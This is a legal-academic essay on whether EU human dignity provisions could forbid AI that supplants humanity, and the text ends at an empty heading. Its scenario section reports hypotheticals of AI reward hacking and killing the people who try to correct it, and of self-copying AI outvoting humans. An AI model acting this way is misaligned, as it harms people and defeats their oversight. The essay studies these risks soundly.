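# Human dignity and human-centric provisions as a possible legal bar on AI displacing humanity

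## The question and the legal terms it needs

Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter) makes human dignity inviolable. Eurac Research, an institute in northern Italy, calls dignity "the mother of all rights" because no law may restrict it and it forms part of the substance of every other right in the Charter. European lawmakers have since added texts on artificial intelligence. The best known is the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, with the stated aim of promoting "human-centric" AI.

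None of these texts mentions machines replacing humanity, but several are worded broadly enough that someone could argue they apply to it. If dignity is inviolable and AI must be human-centric, European law may already forbid developing AI systems that would supplant humanity, may require legislators to forbid it, or may only leave them free to do so.

European politicians have taken up the fear that AI could displace humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warned of a "risk of extinction from AI", and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning before the European Parliament. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites her speech in its review of the assumptions behind such fears. Existing law also gives a reason to ask whether humans must legally remain supreme over AI. Kiškis (2023) describes current AI regulation,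 such as the AI Act, as resting on the preservation of human rights and "human supremacy over AI", though its drafters did not write it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks.

### Three displacement scenarios

"Supplanting humanity" can mean at least three things, and the legal analysis differs for each.

In the most violent form of displacement, AI kills humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect AGI systems by default to pursue goals that people do not want, which would put the two sides in strategic competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. Georg Ress, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, retells an example from three computer scientists in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für das Europarecht und Völkerrecht* (2023). People train a machine with reward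 signals, but it comes to pursue the signals instead of the task. When people try to correct it, it eliminates them to stop them from interfering.

In another scenario, humans survive but lose control. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the pessimists' fear of "human extinction or subjugation". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives an example in *Human Indignity* (2018). Software can copy itself almost without limit, so if AI systems had civil rights, including the vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. No human would have to die or lose the right to vote, but human votes would no longer decide elections.

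In the remaining scenario, humans dwindle and AI takes their place without coercion. Suppose people come to prefer the company of AI systems, and couples have one child on average. Each generation is then half the size of the one before. After ten generations, eight billion people have become about eight million, and AI systems run the firms and offices that people have left empty. Legal writers seem to have paid this case very little attention. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) comes closest, mentioning an old anxiety that humanity "may be creating successors rather than servants".

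The scenarios differ legally in who could complain. People whom an AI system kills, or is about to kill, have a right to life. People who lose control of their government are alive and can point to something they have lost. In the dwindling case there may be no victim, because everyone alive got what they chose and the people who would otherwise have been born never existed. A provision that protects persons will therefore apply most easily to the killing and least easily to the dwindling, if it applies there at all.

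### Forbid, oblige, permit

A legal provision can bear on any of these scenarios with three different strengths.

- **Forbid.** The provision itself bans the act. A laboratory that develops such a system breaks the law at once, and no parliament has to act first.
- **Oblige.** The provision requires legislators to enact a ban. They breach it if they fail to, but the laboratory does nothing unlawful until they act.
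- **Permit.** Legislators may enact a ban if they choose. The provision then helps them to defend it when a company challenges it in court.

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, draws much the same distinction on a related question, whether AI systems should become legal persons, as companies are. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant them that status, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Showing that dignity is a good reason for a ban establishes only that legislators may enact one. Showing that they must requires a separate argument. A provision may also oblige legislators to act against one scenario but not apply to another.

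Timing makes the stronger effects harder to establish. Chesterman points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all presuppose a state that can compel obedience. That might not hold for superintelligence, meaning AI that outstrips humans in almost every field, and the question would then be "whether the human legal order itself would remain sovereign". A court that has lost its power cannot enforce a dignity clause, so the clause can help only if it applies to research and training, while the harm is still a forecast. This is difficult for human rights law, which usually starts from an injured person and works back to whoever caused the injury.

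### The European Union and the Council of Europe

Two separate organisations produced the texts in question. The European Union has 27 member states, which have given it power to make law that binds them and their citizens. The Council of Europe is older, dating from 1949, and has 46 members, among them every EU state but also the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It cannot legislate. It drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join them. (The European Council, to make matters worse, is something else again: the regular meeting of EU heads of state and government.)

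The treaties by which the member states founded and later reshaped the Union rank highest in EU law. The EU Charter has had the same rank since 2009. It binds the EU institutions, and it binds the member states when they implement EU law. Regulations and directives rank below the treaties and the Charter. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation. The AI Act is a regulation, so companies have duties under it without the need for a national statute.

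Such a law begins with recitals, numbered statements of the legislators' reasons, which come before its articles. A judge may use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty by itself. This limit matters here because some of the most sweeping language about humans and AI is in recitals. The Charter has a comparable aid in its Explanations, official notes that courts must take into account.

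The Council of Europe's main human rights treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its 2024 treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), binds only the parties that ratify it. Avbelj's *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society* describes Europe's new AI instruments as preventive frameworks that grant no new individual rights. This suggests that the instruments can apply without an individual victim, as a rule about humankind would have to. But it also means that anyone who goes to court must rely on older rights, which belong to individuals.

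The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, usually when a national court refers a question from a case before it. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints under the Convention, typically from people who say that a state has violated their own rights. A citizen cannot simply ask either court how the law applies to the future of humanity.

Judges at the Court of Justice interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose. To decide whether "human dignity" covers humankind as well as each human, a judge would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then read the neighbouring articles and the Explanations, and then consider what the drafters wanted to achieve. A judge may also use dignity to interpret another provision, without deciding the case on dignity alone, because dignity takes several forms in EU law. *Human Dignity as a Principle of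 Interpretation of European Union Law* (Neagoe, 2025) lists four: a founding value, a right, the basis of the other rights and a general principle.

The Strasbourg court also treats the Convention as a "living instrument", which means reading it in the light of present-day conditions. This doctrine is the most obvious way a text from 1950 could come to apply to AI. Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) recommends using it case by case, building on existing judgments, and describes the case law on AI as still in its initial stages. A court that proceeds case by case is unlikely to begin by ruling on whether AI may displace humanity.

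### Two readings of the same provisions

On the *prohibitive reading*, existing dignity or human-centric provisions forbid developing AI that would supplant humanity. On the *individual-rights reading*, the same provisions protect particular persons and have no bearing on whether humankind continues or stays in charge.

Most writing on AI and dignity fits the individual-rights reading, usually without arguing for it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, start from the Charter and sort violations of dignity into three kinds: humiliation, the use of a person as a mere means, and the rejection of what a person has to offer, which makes "an individual superfluous". Their examples are opaque decisions, data collection for advertising, and automation that casts whole communities of workers as superfluous. The last comes close to displacement. Even so, the wrong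 is done to each of those workers, and it would be the same wrong if humanity as a whole were flourishing. (They are also writing about values for engineers to design by, which they expressly distinguish from the legal interpretation of rights.)

Wording that seems to support the prohibitive reading can come from an argument about individual rights. In Charles Darwin University's *‘AI is not intelligent at all’*, the legal scholar Maria Randazzo says that "Humankind must not be treated as a means to an end". The rights that Randazzo finds under threat are privacy, non-discrimination, user autonomy and intellectual property, which all belong to particular people.

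### Who comes near the prohibitive reading

A search of English and German sources in late 2026 found no court that has adopted the prohibitive reading, and no scholar who bases a ban on the Charter, the AI Act or the AI Convention. The search consisted of only a few queries, so someone may well have defended this reading, particularly in another language.

The closest match is Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, who argues from the character of law in general. According to Tzimas, legal systems rest on the assumptions that humans are the most intellectually developed beings and that human welfare is the ultimate goal, and human rights express this human-centredness. Tzimas draws two arguments from this. The first is that if AGI is likely enough to turn hostile, human rights create an "obligation to terminate research" that leads towards it, and the work has to stop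 while AGI is still a stage away. The second applies even to friendly AGI. Human-centredness could not survive the arrival of entities at least as intelligent as humans, and since "no legal system can legitimize the destruction of its foundations", human rights cannot legitimise AGI.

It is unclear how strong a legal effect Tzimas has in mind. Tzimas writes that some stages of AI development may turn out to be "illegal under human rights", which describes a prohibition. The obligation to terminate research sounds like a duty on states, though Tzimas does not say who bears it. The argument from foundations concludes that human rights "can justify certain restrictions", which would permit restrictions but not require them. In the conclusion, Tzimas proposes using human rights to "discourage" AGI.

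The argument from foundations has a gap too. Law presupposes many facts without requiring that they continue. Inheritance law presupposes that people die, but it does not forbid a cure for ageing. The law may presuppose in the same way that humans are the most intelligent beings. To establish a prohibition, Tzimas would have to show that the law also protects this fact. A general appeal to human-centredness does not show that, though a specific provision might. Tzimas also leaves the matter open. The article goes on to sketch a "post-human" legal order in case AGI arrives anyway, and Tzimas's later book, *Legal and ethical challenges of artificial intelligence from an international law perspective* (2021), explores what rights and obligations AI might have as a new kind of legal person.

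Ress writes that the law must do everything to prevent a situation in which human action no longer has any effect on autonomous machines. But Ress only asks whether constitutions already oblige states to regulate AI development and, if necessary, contain it. Ress also thinks that the Charter and existing rules on product safety, data protection and discrimination are apparently insufficient, and proposes a new fundamental right to AI that people can control and limit. This proposal suggests that Ress probably does not believe the Charter already contains such a guarantee.

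Chesterman likewise discusses a ban as a law that has yet to be made. Such a ban might cover systems capable of unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or forming their own goals, and could be modelled on the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. Chesterman doubts that it would work well, because development could move offshore and lawmakers would struggle to define the threshold. The chapter is not a study of EU law, so its omission of the Charter proves little.

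Barna Miskolczi, a Hungarian prosecutor and the chief codifier of Hungary's criminal code, takes the opposite position. *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence* argues that bans address people, who will break them out of curiosity, greed or desire for power. Miskolczi would instead give up "total human dominance" and recognise AGI systems as legal persons whom the law can address directly. Although Hungary is in the EU and Miskolczi mentions the AI Act's prohibitions, the paper never considers whether European dignity law might prevent this.

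### Which dignity?

Anyone defending the prohibitive reading also has to define "dignity". Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, complain that critics of AI often leave its meaning unclear, and note that the AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. They distinguish two families of meaning. Intrinsic dignity is the worth every human has by being human. Status dignity depends on rank, conduct or merit, so people can have more or less of it and can lose it.

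The distinction complicates the claim that AI would destroy human dignity, because intrinsic dignity is unconditional and, strictly speaking, nothing can destroy it. Rueda and colleagues interpret such a claim charitably to mean that someone treats a person as if that person had no dignity. This interpretation works reasonably well when an AI system kills people or rules them without regard for their will. It is much less clear who treats whom that way when a population shrinks by its own choices.

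Status dignity fits displacement better than intrinsic dignity does. The "indignity for humanity" that Yampolskiy says comes from "being relegated to an inferior place in the world" is a loss of rank. But the inviolable dignity of post-war human rights law is intrinsic and does not depend on rank. Some philosophers whom Rueda and colleagues cite would also extend intrinsic dignity to machines with the right properties, so humanity's AI successors might have a claim to it too.

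## Articles 1 and 3 of the EU Charter: dignity of each person or of humanity

Article 1 of the Charter reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The Charter does not define dignity (European Union, 2016), so a judge has to turn to the Explanations, notes on each article that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces online. According to the note in FRA's *Article 1*, "the dignity of the human person" is a fundamental right in itself and the real basis of all the others. Nobody may therefore use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity. Because dignity is part of the substance of every Charter right, the authorities must respect it even when they restrict that right.

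Some of the drafters doubted that dignity should be an enforceable right. A body called the Convention, which is unrelated to the European Convention on Human Rights, wrote the Charter in 1999 and 2000. Its members came from governments, parliaments and the European Commission. Its steering committee, the Praesidium, circulated their amendments of May 2000 in *Draft Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2000). In one of them Lord Goldsmith, for the British government, warned that making dignity an enforceable right might lead to "obligations of uncertain scope and effect". Alvaro Rodríguez Bereijo, for the Spanish prime minister, thought that dignity was not strictly an actionable right. The Explanation contradicts both men, so in principle a claimant can rely on Article 1 alone. But Goldsmith was right that the scope of the obligations is uncertain, and the prohibitive reading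 depends on that scope.

### Why no benefit can outweigh dignity

Most Charter rights can give way to other interests. Article 52 lets legislators limit a right if they do so by law, leave its essence intact and respect proportionality, which means that the limit must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for it, and not burden the right more than the aim justifies. When legislators ban a product, for example, a court can weigh public safety against the manufacturer's freedom to conduct a business. Dignity seems not to allow this kind of weighing. If developing some AI system violated human dignity, the developer could not justify the project by pointing to the diseases it would cure.

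The Charter's text gives good but not conclusive support for the view that dignity cannot be outweighed. Article 52, which allows limits on Charter rights, has no express exception for dignity. The argument rests instead on the word "inviolable" and on the rule that authorities must respect dignity even where they restrict a right. In its Explanations of September 2000, the Praesidium of the Convention wrote that the ban on slavery "may not be limited at all", but it wrote no such sentence about Article 1. Still, it is hard to see what "inviolable" could mean if a sufficiently useful project could outweigh dignity.

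If dignity is absolute, no benefit can justify a practice that violates it, so the parties will argue about whether dignity applies at all. This probably makes courts cautious about applying it. Cars kill thousands of people in the EU every year, as everyone who makes or licenses them knows. If exposing people to a risk of death violated their dignity, cars would be illegal however useful they were. A violation therefore has to involve more than exposure to risk, such as treating a person as a mere object, which is the German constitutional court's test.

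Dignity is also hard to apply when the future is uncertain. Even if it rules out every violation, it does not settle what to do about a system with a 5% chance of leading to one. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which precautions are enough, which reintroduces the weighing of benefits against drawbacks.

### The case for a dignity of humanity

Article 2 of the Charter gives the right to life to "everyone", and Article 4 provides that "no one" may be subjected to torture. Article 1 protects "human dignity" without referring to individuals in this way, and the ordinary meaning of that expression is wide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* notes that it can denote "the special elevation of the human species" as well as the basic entitlements of each individual.

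The drafting history gives this argument some support. The version that members were amending in May 2000 protected "the dignity of the human person". The complete draft that the Convention's Praesidium issued in July protected "the dignity of the person". By late September, Article 1 had its present wording, which does not mention the person. Pervenche Berès, a French member of the European Parliament, had meanwhile proposed a version that was clearly about the individual, "Everyone shall be entitled to respect for and protection of his dignity", but the Convention did not adopt it.

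Article 1 requires that dignity be both respected and protected. Public authorities respect dignity by not violating it themselves, but to protect it they must also act against others who would violate it. This distinction matters because the Charter addresses public authorities, while private companies build most of the advanced AI systems. If Article 1 covers displacement, the duty to respect dignity would forbid the EU to fund a system that would supplant humanity, and the duty to protect it would oblige legislators to stop a company from building one. The company itself would probably not breach Article 1 by building the system, so even a successful prohibitive reading would mostly oblige legislators to act rather than bind companies directly.

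Under the Charter's preamble, enjoyment of its rights entails responsibilities "to the human community and to future generations". This completes the prohibitive reading, on which dignity belongs to humanity as well as to each human, and legislators must protect it against private actors and consider people not yet born. An AI system that supplanted humanity would end the human community, and on this reading no benefit could justify that, because dignity is absolute.

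However, the preamble is a weak basis for a duty on legislators, because it places the responsibilities on those who enjoy the rights. The content of those responsibilities is also unclear, and official guidance is lacking. FRA's *Preamble* lists no judgment on the preamble and has no Explanation for it.

### The case for the dignity of each person

But the same preamble also says that the Union "places the individual at the heart of its activities". This sentence is missing from the July draft and appears in the September text of the Convention's Praesidium, so the drafters added it in the same two months in which they removed the reference to the person from Article 1. This suggests that they did not mean to shift protection from individuals to humankind.

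The change in Article 1 may simply have brought the English wording closer to the German. The German version of the July draft, the Praesidium of the Convention's *Charta der Grundrechte* (2000), already had the heading "Würde des Menschen", the phrase that the German constitution uses and that translators usually render as "human dignity". The September Explanations do not give a reason for the change.

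The word "person" was also awkward because it raised the question of which individuals count. In amendments that the Convention's Praesidium collected in May, Gabriel Cisneros Laborda of Spain wanted Article 1 to protect "each human being", so that nobody could exclude anyone by defining "person" narrowly. Piero Melograni of Italy wanted the right to life to belong to "every person", because "everyone" might lead to a general ban on abortion. Leaving out "person" would have avoided this dispute without making humankind a holder of dignity.

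The Explanation kept the phrase "the dignity of the human person" after it was removed from the article, and it rules out harm to "another person". It quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which attributes dignity to "all members of the human family". On this wording, the members of the family hold dignity, and they hold it equally, which would make little sense if the holder were a single collective. Later uses of the word in the Charter concern particular people. The elderly have a right to "a life of dignity", and workers have a right to conditions that respect their dignity.

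National constitutions also matter, because Article 52 requires courts to interpret rights that come from common constitutional traditions in harmony with those traditions. FRA lists many of the constitutional clauses on dignity. Sweden's protects the dignity "of the individual" and Poland's the dignity "of the person", while Germany's and Finland's refer only to "human dignity". Portugal's comes closest to a rule about technology, since it requires the law to guarantee the "personal dignity and genetic identity" of the human person, above all when people create, develop or use technologies. This duty to legislate is more than most constitutions offer, but it still concerns the individual person rather than humanity as a whole.

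The individual-rights reading fits the wording and its context better. The best evidence for the prohibitive reading is an unexplained change of phrase in one article, but the official note to that article refers to the person whenever it describes what the article does.

### What the list in Article 3 implies

Article 3 protects everyone's physical and mental integrity. Its second paragraph is the one place in the Charter's title on dignity where the drafters dealt with particular technologies. "In the fields of medicine and biology", it requires respect "in particular" for free and informed consent and for three prohibitions:

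- eugenic practices, in particular those aiming at the selection of persons;
- making money from the human body or its parts as such;
- the reproductive cloning of human beings.

An opponent of the prohibitive reading can infer that the drafters named the technologies they wanted to ban, and AI is not among them. The drafters had the chance to protect more. The May collection of the Praesidium of the Convention contains several proposals that come close to protecting the species, but none of them is in the final text. Johannes Voggenhuber and Kathalijne Buitenweg wanted to forbid changes to the genome of a person's descendants, as the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention does in the text excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. Two Dutch parliamentarians wanted to ban human-animal hybrids and to remove the opening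 reference to medicine and biology, which they found too restrictive. Cisneros Laborda proposed that all human life must result from the fusion of human gametes, because researchers were looking for ways to create life without a man and a woman.

Observers noticed the gap at the time. COMECE (2000), which represents Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, complained that the Convention seemed to have put the interests of biomedical research before basic ethical values. Given how science was developing, it would have preferred a general clause guaranteeing "absolute respect of human life and human dignity". COMECE was mainly concerned with cloning for medical research, but it evidently did not think that Article 1 already guaranteed this respect.

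The official note on cloning explains how to treat a practice that is missing from the list. According to FRA's *Article 3*, the Charter prohibits only reproductive cloning. It "neither authorises nor prohibits other forms of cloning", and legislators remain free to ban them. If AI that would supplant humanity has the same status, the Charter permits a ban but does not require one.

The inference from silence has limits, though. The words "in particular" leave the list open, and Andrew Duff, a British member of the European Parliament, said in May 2000 that it was not exhaustive, to allow for future developments. None of the amendments to Articles 1 and 3 mentions computers or artificial intelligence, so the drafters did not consider and reject a ban on displacement by AI. An express ban on a practice also does not prove that dignity would otherwise allow it. Rijk van Dam, a Dutch member,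 pointed out that the ban on torture already followed from Articles 1 and 3, but the Convention still kept a separate article on torture. Jürgen Gnauck, a minister from the German state of Thuringia, wanted to delete the list of biomedical principles because he thought Article 1 and the general right to integrity should provide enough protection against abuse without it.

A defender of the prohibitive reading will instead infer from the list that dignity can justify banning a technology. The best example is reproductive cloning, which the Charter bans even though it has no obvious victim. The doctors and the prospective parents may agree to it, and the clone would not exist without it. Ingo Friedrich, a German member, wanted to ban every form of cloning as the only way to ensure that human beings remain unique, which sounds more like a concern for humankind than for any patient. The German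 Law Journal's *Fundamental rights concerning biomedicine in the constitutional treaty* similarly describes worries about "radical changes to the terms of human existence", and displacement by AI would be at least as radical.

This shows that the Charter can protect something even when no injured person complains, but it is much less clear that it protects humankind. Article 3 is titled "Right to the integrity of the person", and one can object to cloning for the clone's sake, since others would have chosen that person's genes in order to copy somebody. According to the note in FRA's collection, the ban on eugenics is narrow, although it looks like a rule about the species. It covers organised selection programmes with measures such as sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy and compulsory ethnic marriage. These are all international crimes that have victims.

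Each of the banned practices also uses human bodies or determines which humans come into existence, whereas training an AI system does neither. The list therefore gives legislators good support for banning a dangerous technology in the name of dignity, but it gives rather little support to the claim that Article 1 already contains an unwritten ban.

### Empowerment and constraint

These disputes about wording reflect an older disagreement about what dignity is for. Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001) set out two opposed conceptions in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*. *Dignity as empowerment* bases human rights on the intrinsic dignity of humans, which it equates with individual autonomy. It gives people claims to live by their own choices. *Dignity as constraint* covers approaches that start from duties, under which dignity can limit what people do even if everyone involved agrees.

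If someone wants to sell a kidney, the empowerment conception counts their informed choice strongly in favour of allowing the sale, whereas on the constraint conception dignity can forbid it regardless. Article 3(2) contains both ideas, because its consent requirement empowers the patient and its ban on financial gain constrains the willing seller. So the claim that dignity in the Charter is always about autonomy is not enough to dismiss the prohibitive reading.

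The prohibitive reading must treat dignity as a constraint that holds even against consent, because people might consent to their own displacement. But such a constraint can still protect the dignity of an individual person, as when the rule against selling a kidney constrains the seller for the sake of the seller's own dignity. To bar displacement, the reading must also assume that humankind as such has dignity, or that individuals owe it a duty to continue, and neither assumption follows from the idea of constraint.

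Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, although they base it on the vulnerability of people who act and choose, not on autonomy alone. Their earlier article, *Human Dignity, Human Rights, and Human Genetics* (1998), considered whether dignity requires bans on commercialising the human genome, altering the human germ line and reproductive cloning. It concluded only that dignity has a legitimate place in debates about genetics.

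In *Human dignity*, Caulfield and Brownsword observe that people increasingly use dignity as "a form of general condemnation" of new biotechnologies and as a blanket justification for restricting them. They consider this a marked departure from the traditional view, which human rights had shaped, and a dubious justification on its own. The prohibitive reading is open to the same criticism if its defenders cannot explain whom displacement would wrong and how.

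A third conception might serve them better. In *Human dignity, biolaw, and the basis of moral community*, Brownsword argues that dignity, as currently contested, gives lawmakers no clear guidance. He proposes treating it as a precondition for any moral community, meaning a setting in which humans try to do the right thing and take responsibility for their freely chosen actions. People share such a setting, so it could be damaged without injuring any particular person. But this is a philosophical proposal, and neither Article 1 nor its Explanation contains anything like it.

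### The three scenarios

If AI kills humans, the individual-rights reading is enough for the law to apply. A system likely to kill everyone in the EU is likely to kill each person there, and legislators owe each of them protection. On the prohibitive reading, killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people because humankind also ends, while on the individual-rights reading it is only slightly worse. This difference would rarely affect the legal result, since either outcome would justify a ban.

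It is harder to show that Article 1 applies as well as the right to life. The developer does not intend anyone to die, and the comparison with cars suggests that creating a lethal risk does not by itself violate dignity. One could reasonably answer that a developer who risks everyone's life for profit treats people as mere means, but a court would have to accept that argument before the absolute protection of dignity applied.

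The two readings differ more sharply over loss of control. Some forms of it plainly injure individuals. If an AI system decides where people live and what they may say, each of them loses freedoms that the Charter guarantees, and dignity as empowerment applies directly. But suppose that elected parliaments gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Citizens keep their homes, incomes and votes, but the votes no longer decide anything. Together they have lost all political control, though each citizen's share of it was tiny. On the prohibitive reading, that collective loss can count as an injury to the dignity of humanity. A defender of the individual-rights reading can reply that every citizen has a right to an effective vote, but this argument relies more on the law of elections and democracy than on dignity.

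Consent also complicates this scenario. If majorities voted for each step, dignity as empowerment supports both sides, since the majority exercised its autonomy while the minority lost much of its own. Only a conception of dignity that constrains majorities could forbid the transfer itself. Brownsword's idea of a moral community fits well, because people who no longer make any important decisions have little left to take responsibility for.

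Peaceful replacement, in which the human population dwindles through people's own choices, is the hardest case for the prohibitive reading. On the individual-rights reading, Article 1 does not apply because nobody's rights have been violated. Dignity understood as empowerment even weighs against interfering with those choices. The Charter guarantees respect for private life and the right to found a family, and people who decide not to found one are exercising the same freedom.

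The preamble's responsibilities to future generations give less support than they seem to for a bar on peaceful replacement. They most naturally mean that people should consider the interests of whoever comes later, for instance by not leaving them a ruined environment. If no one comes later, no future person's interests are harmed. The responsibilities would cover peaceful replacement only if they included ensuring that later generations exist. That would be a surprising duty to find in a preamble, and people who choose not to have children would seem to breach it.

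A defender could narrow the claim so that dignity forbids replacement by machines but not low birth rates from other causes. This avoids the absurd result, but nothing in Article 1 distinguishes between the causes of a decline. It would also be difficult to say when the violation takes place, because in a decline over ten generations, no single birth cohort or company ends humanity.

Dignity as constraint offers the best solution, because it can apply even where there is no victim. Legislators could ban or restrict AI companions on grounds of dignity, much as the Charter's drafters banned reproductive cloning. However, they could not use every possible means to preserve humanity. Article 3 protects the bodily integrity of every living person, so the Charter would stop a state from forcing people to have children even if the population would otherwise slowly disappear.

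## Human dignity in the EU court's biotechnology cases

The wording of Article 1 does not settle whether humankind can hold dignity, so this section looks at how the Court of Justice has used the concept in patent cases where a new technology seemed to threaten dignity. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention commercially for a limited period. Directive 98/44/EC, which the EU adopted in 1998 to encourage investment in biotechnology, requires member states to grant patents on biotechnological inventions, within ethical limits.

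Article 5 of the directive bars patents on the human body at any stage of its development, but allows them on a gene or other element isolated from the body by a technical process. Article 6(1) excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or *ordre public* (roughly, public policy). Article 6(2) gives examples, including processes for cloning human beings and "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". According to recital 38, the list is not exhaustive, and processes that offend against human dignity are "obviously also excluded". The recital's example is the production of chimeras, organisms that combine human and animal cells.

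### The Dutch challenge to the directive

In *Netherlands v Parliament and Council* (2001), the Dutch government asked the Court of Justice to annul the whole directive. It did so at the request of the Dutch parliament, where members had objected to the genetic manipulation of plants and animals. Italy and Norway supported the challenge. The Dutch government gave six grounds, and the Court's press release presents human dignity as the main one. The government argued that the directive reduced living human matter to a means to an end by allowing patents on isolated parts of the human body. It also complained that the directive did not require anyone to check whether donors and recipients had consented.

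The Court accepted that it had to ensure respect for "the fundamental right to human dignity and integrity" when reviewing EU laws. The Charter was not yet binding, so it relied on the general principles of EU law, which rank above directives. It could in principle have annulled the directive for violating dignity.

The judges found no violation. Under the directive, neither the human body itself nor the mere discovery of a gene could be patented. An applicant had to combine the natural element with a technical process and explain its industrial use. The judges also pointed to the exclusions in Article 6 and recital 38. They concluded that the human body "effectively remains unavailable and inalienable" and that the directive therefore safeguarded dignity.

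The Court rejected the complaint about consent because the directive governs only the grant of patents. It does not cover what happens before or after the grant, including research and the use of patented products. This reasoning matters more for AI because it leaves legislators free to restrict or prohibit that research through other laws. It therefore supports the weakest of the three legal effects, a permission to legislate.

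The judgment also concerns the actions of EU institutions, not those of scientists. If the EU passed a law to promote replacing humans with AI, a member state could challenge it on grounds of dignity. The EU's failure to ban such AI could not be challenged in the same way, because there would be no law for the Court to annul.

Another part of the case suggests how judges might treat forecasts. The Netherlands and Norway argued that biotechnology patents would deprive developing countries of control over their biological resources, contrary to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Court replied that these risks were hypothetical and came at most from how people might use the directive, and it refused to assume them without evidence. This argument concerned a treaty and not dignity, but a claim that an EU law will lead to displacement by AI would have much the same form, so a claimant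 would need evidence connecting the law to that outcome.

### *Brüstle* and the wide meaning of "embryo"

Ten years later the Court had to interpret one of the directive's bans. The German researcher Oliver Brüstle held a patent, filed in 1997, on immature nerve cells made from human embryonic stem cells. Doctors might transplant the nerve cells into people with diseases such as Parkinson's. Researchers take the stem cells from an embryo about five days after fertilisation, which destroys the embryo. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court what the directive meant by "human embryos", a term it does not define.

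In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V.* (2011), the Court inferred from the preamble that legislators wanted to rule out patents on any invention that might compromise respect for human dignity. It therefore defined "human embryo" widely, to include every human egg from fertilisation onwards. The term also covers an unfertilised egg if scientists have transplanted the nucleus of a mature cell into it or stimulated it to divide without sperm (parthenogenesis).

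Brüstle's patent claims did not mention destroying embryos. The Court held that the ban still applied if the invention required their destruction, even if that had happened long before anyone used the invention. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, an applicant could avoid the ban by "skilful drafting of the claim".

In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace eV* (2011), Advocate General Yves Bot, whose role was to propose a solution before the judges decided, illustrated the point with proceedings before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They concerned captors who had allegedly killed prisoners to traffic in their organs. Bot imagined that the captors had instead performed experiments on the prisoners and made a patentable discovery. He thought it would be unacceptable for a patent office to ignore the killings because the application did not mention them.

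Bot also wrote that dignity applies not only to an existing person but also to the human body from fertilisation. This is probably the most useful sentence in the case for the prohibitive reading, since it extends dignity beyond people who are already alive. But it extends dignity only to an earlier stage of an individual human body, not to humankind as a whole.

The Court defined the embryo only for the purposes of the patent ban and declined to address medical or ethical questions. It repeated that the directive does not regulate the use of embryos in research. Research use falls under the ban only when someone seeks a patent on it. Bot likewise thought that member states were free to authorise research under their own conditions, and he warned against drawing legal conclusions for other areas that relate to human life.

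The judgment's relevance to Article 1 of the Charter is also unclear. Nuevo López (2012), in *Dignidad humana y patentabilidad de invenciones biomédicas*, interprets the judgment as extending the Charter's guarantee of dignity to the embryo. Bot had cited the Charter, which was binding by then, but the judges relied on the directive and its preamble. They used dignity to determine the scope of a statutory ban, without holding that embryos have a right under Article 1.

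### A narrower test in *International Stem Cell*

The Court soon considered parthenogenesis again. International Stem Cell Corporation had applied for two British patents, one on stem cells made from unfertilised human eggs and one on synthetic corneas grown from such cells. Chemical or electrical stimulation makes the eggs divide for about five days. They lack the paternal DNA needed to develop further, so according to the science before the Court they could never become a baby. The British patent office still refused both applications because the Court had classified such eggs as embryos in *Brüstle*.

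The company argued that the judges had meant to cover only organisms that could develop into a human being. The patent office itself pointed out that the written submissions in *Brüstle* might have described the science inaccurately. The referring English court thought excluding these eggs did not balance dignity against the encouragement of research at all.

In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the Court ruled that an unfertilised egg that has begun to develop is an embryo only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". The national court had to decide whether the eggs had that capacity, using knowledge that international medical science had sufficiently tried and tested. The company had already amended its applications to exclude further genetic manipulation that might give the eggs that capacity. Minssen and Nordberg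 describe the judgment as "a crucial limitation" of the broad interpretation in *Brüstle*.

The new test makes it harder to extend *Brüstle* to AI, because it ties the wide reading of "embryo" to an organism's capacity to develop into a human being, which no AI system has. The test only defines an embryo and leaves other threats to dignity open. For those threats, however, *Brüstle* offers only a general method of interpretation, since its rule about embryos would not apply.

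The test also depends on present scientific knowledge. There is no established science for predicting whether a particular line of AI research will lead to displacement, and experts disagree widely. If the court required knowledge as well tested as in this case, it would probably not find that a given training run leads to the end of human control. But this case concerned what an existing cell can do, and the judges might accept weaker evidence about a future catastrophe.

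### The One of Us initiative

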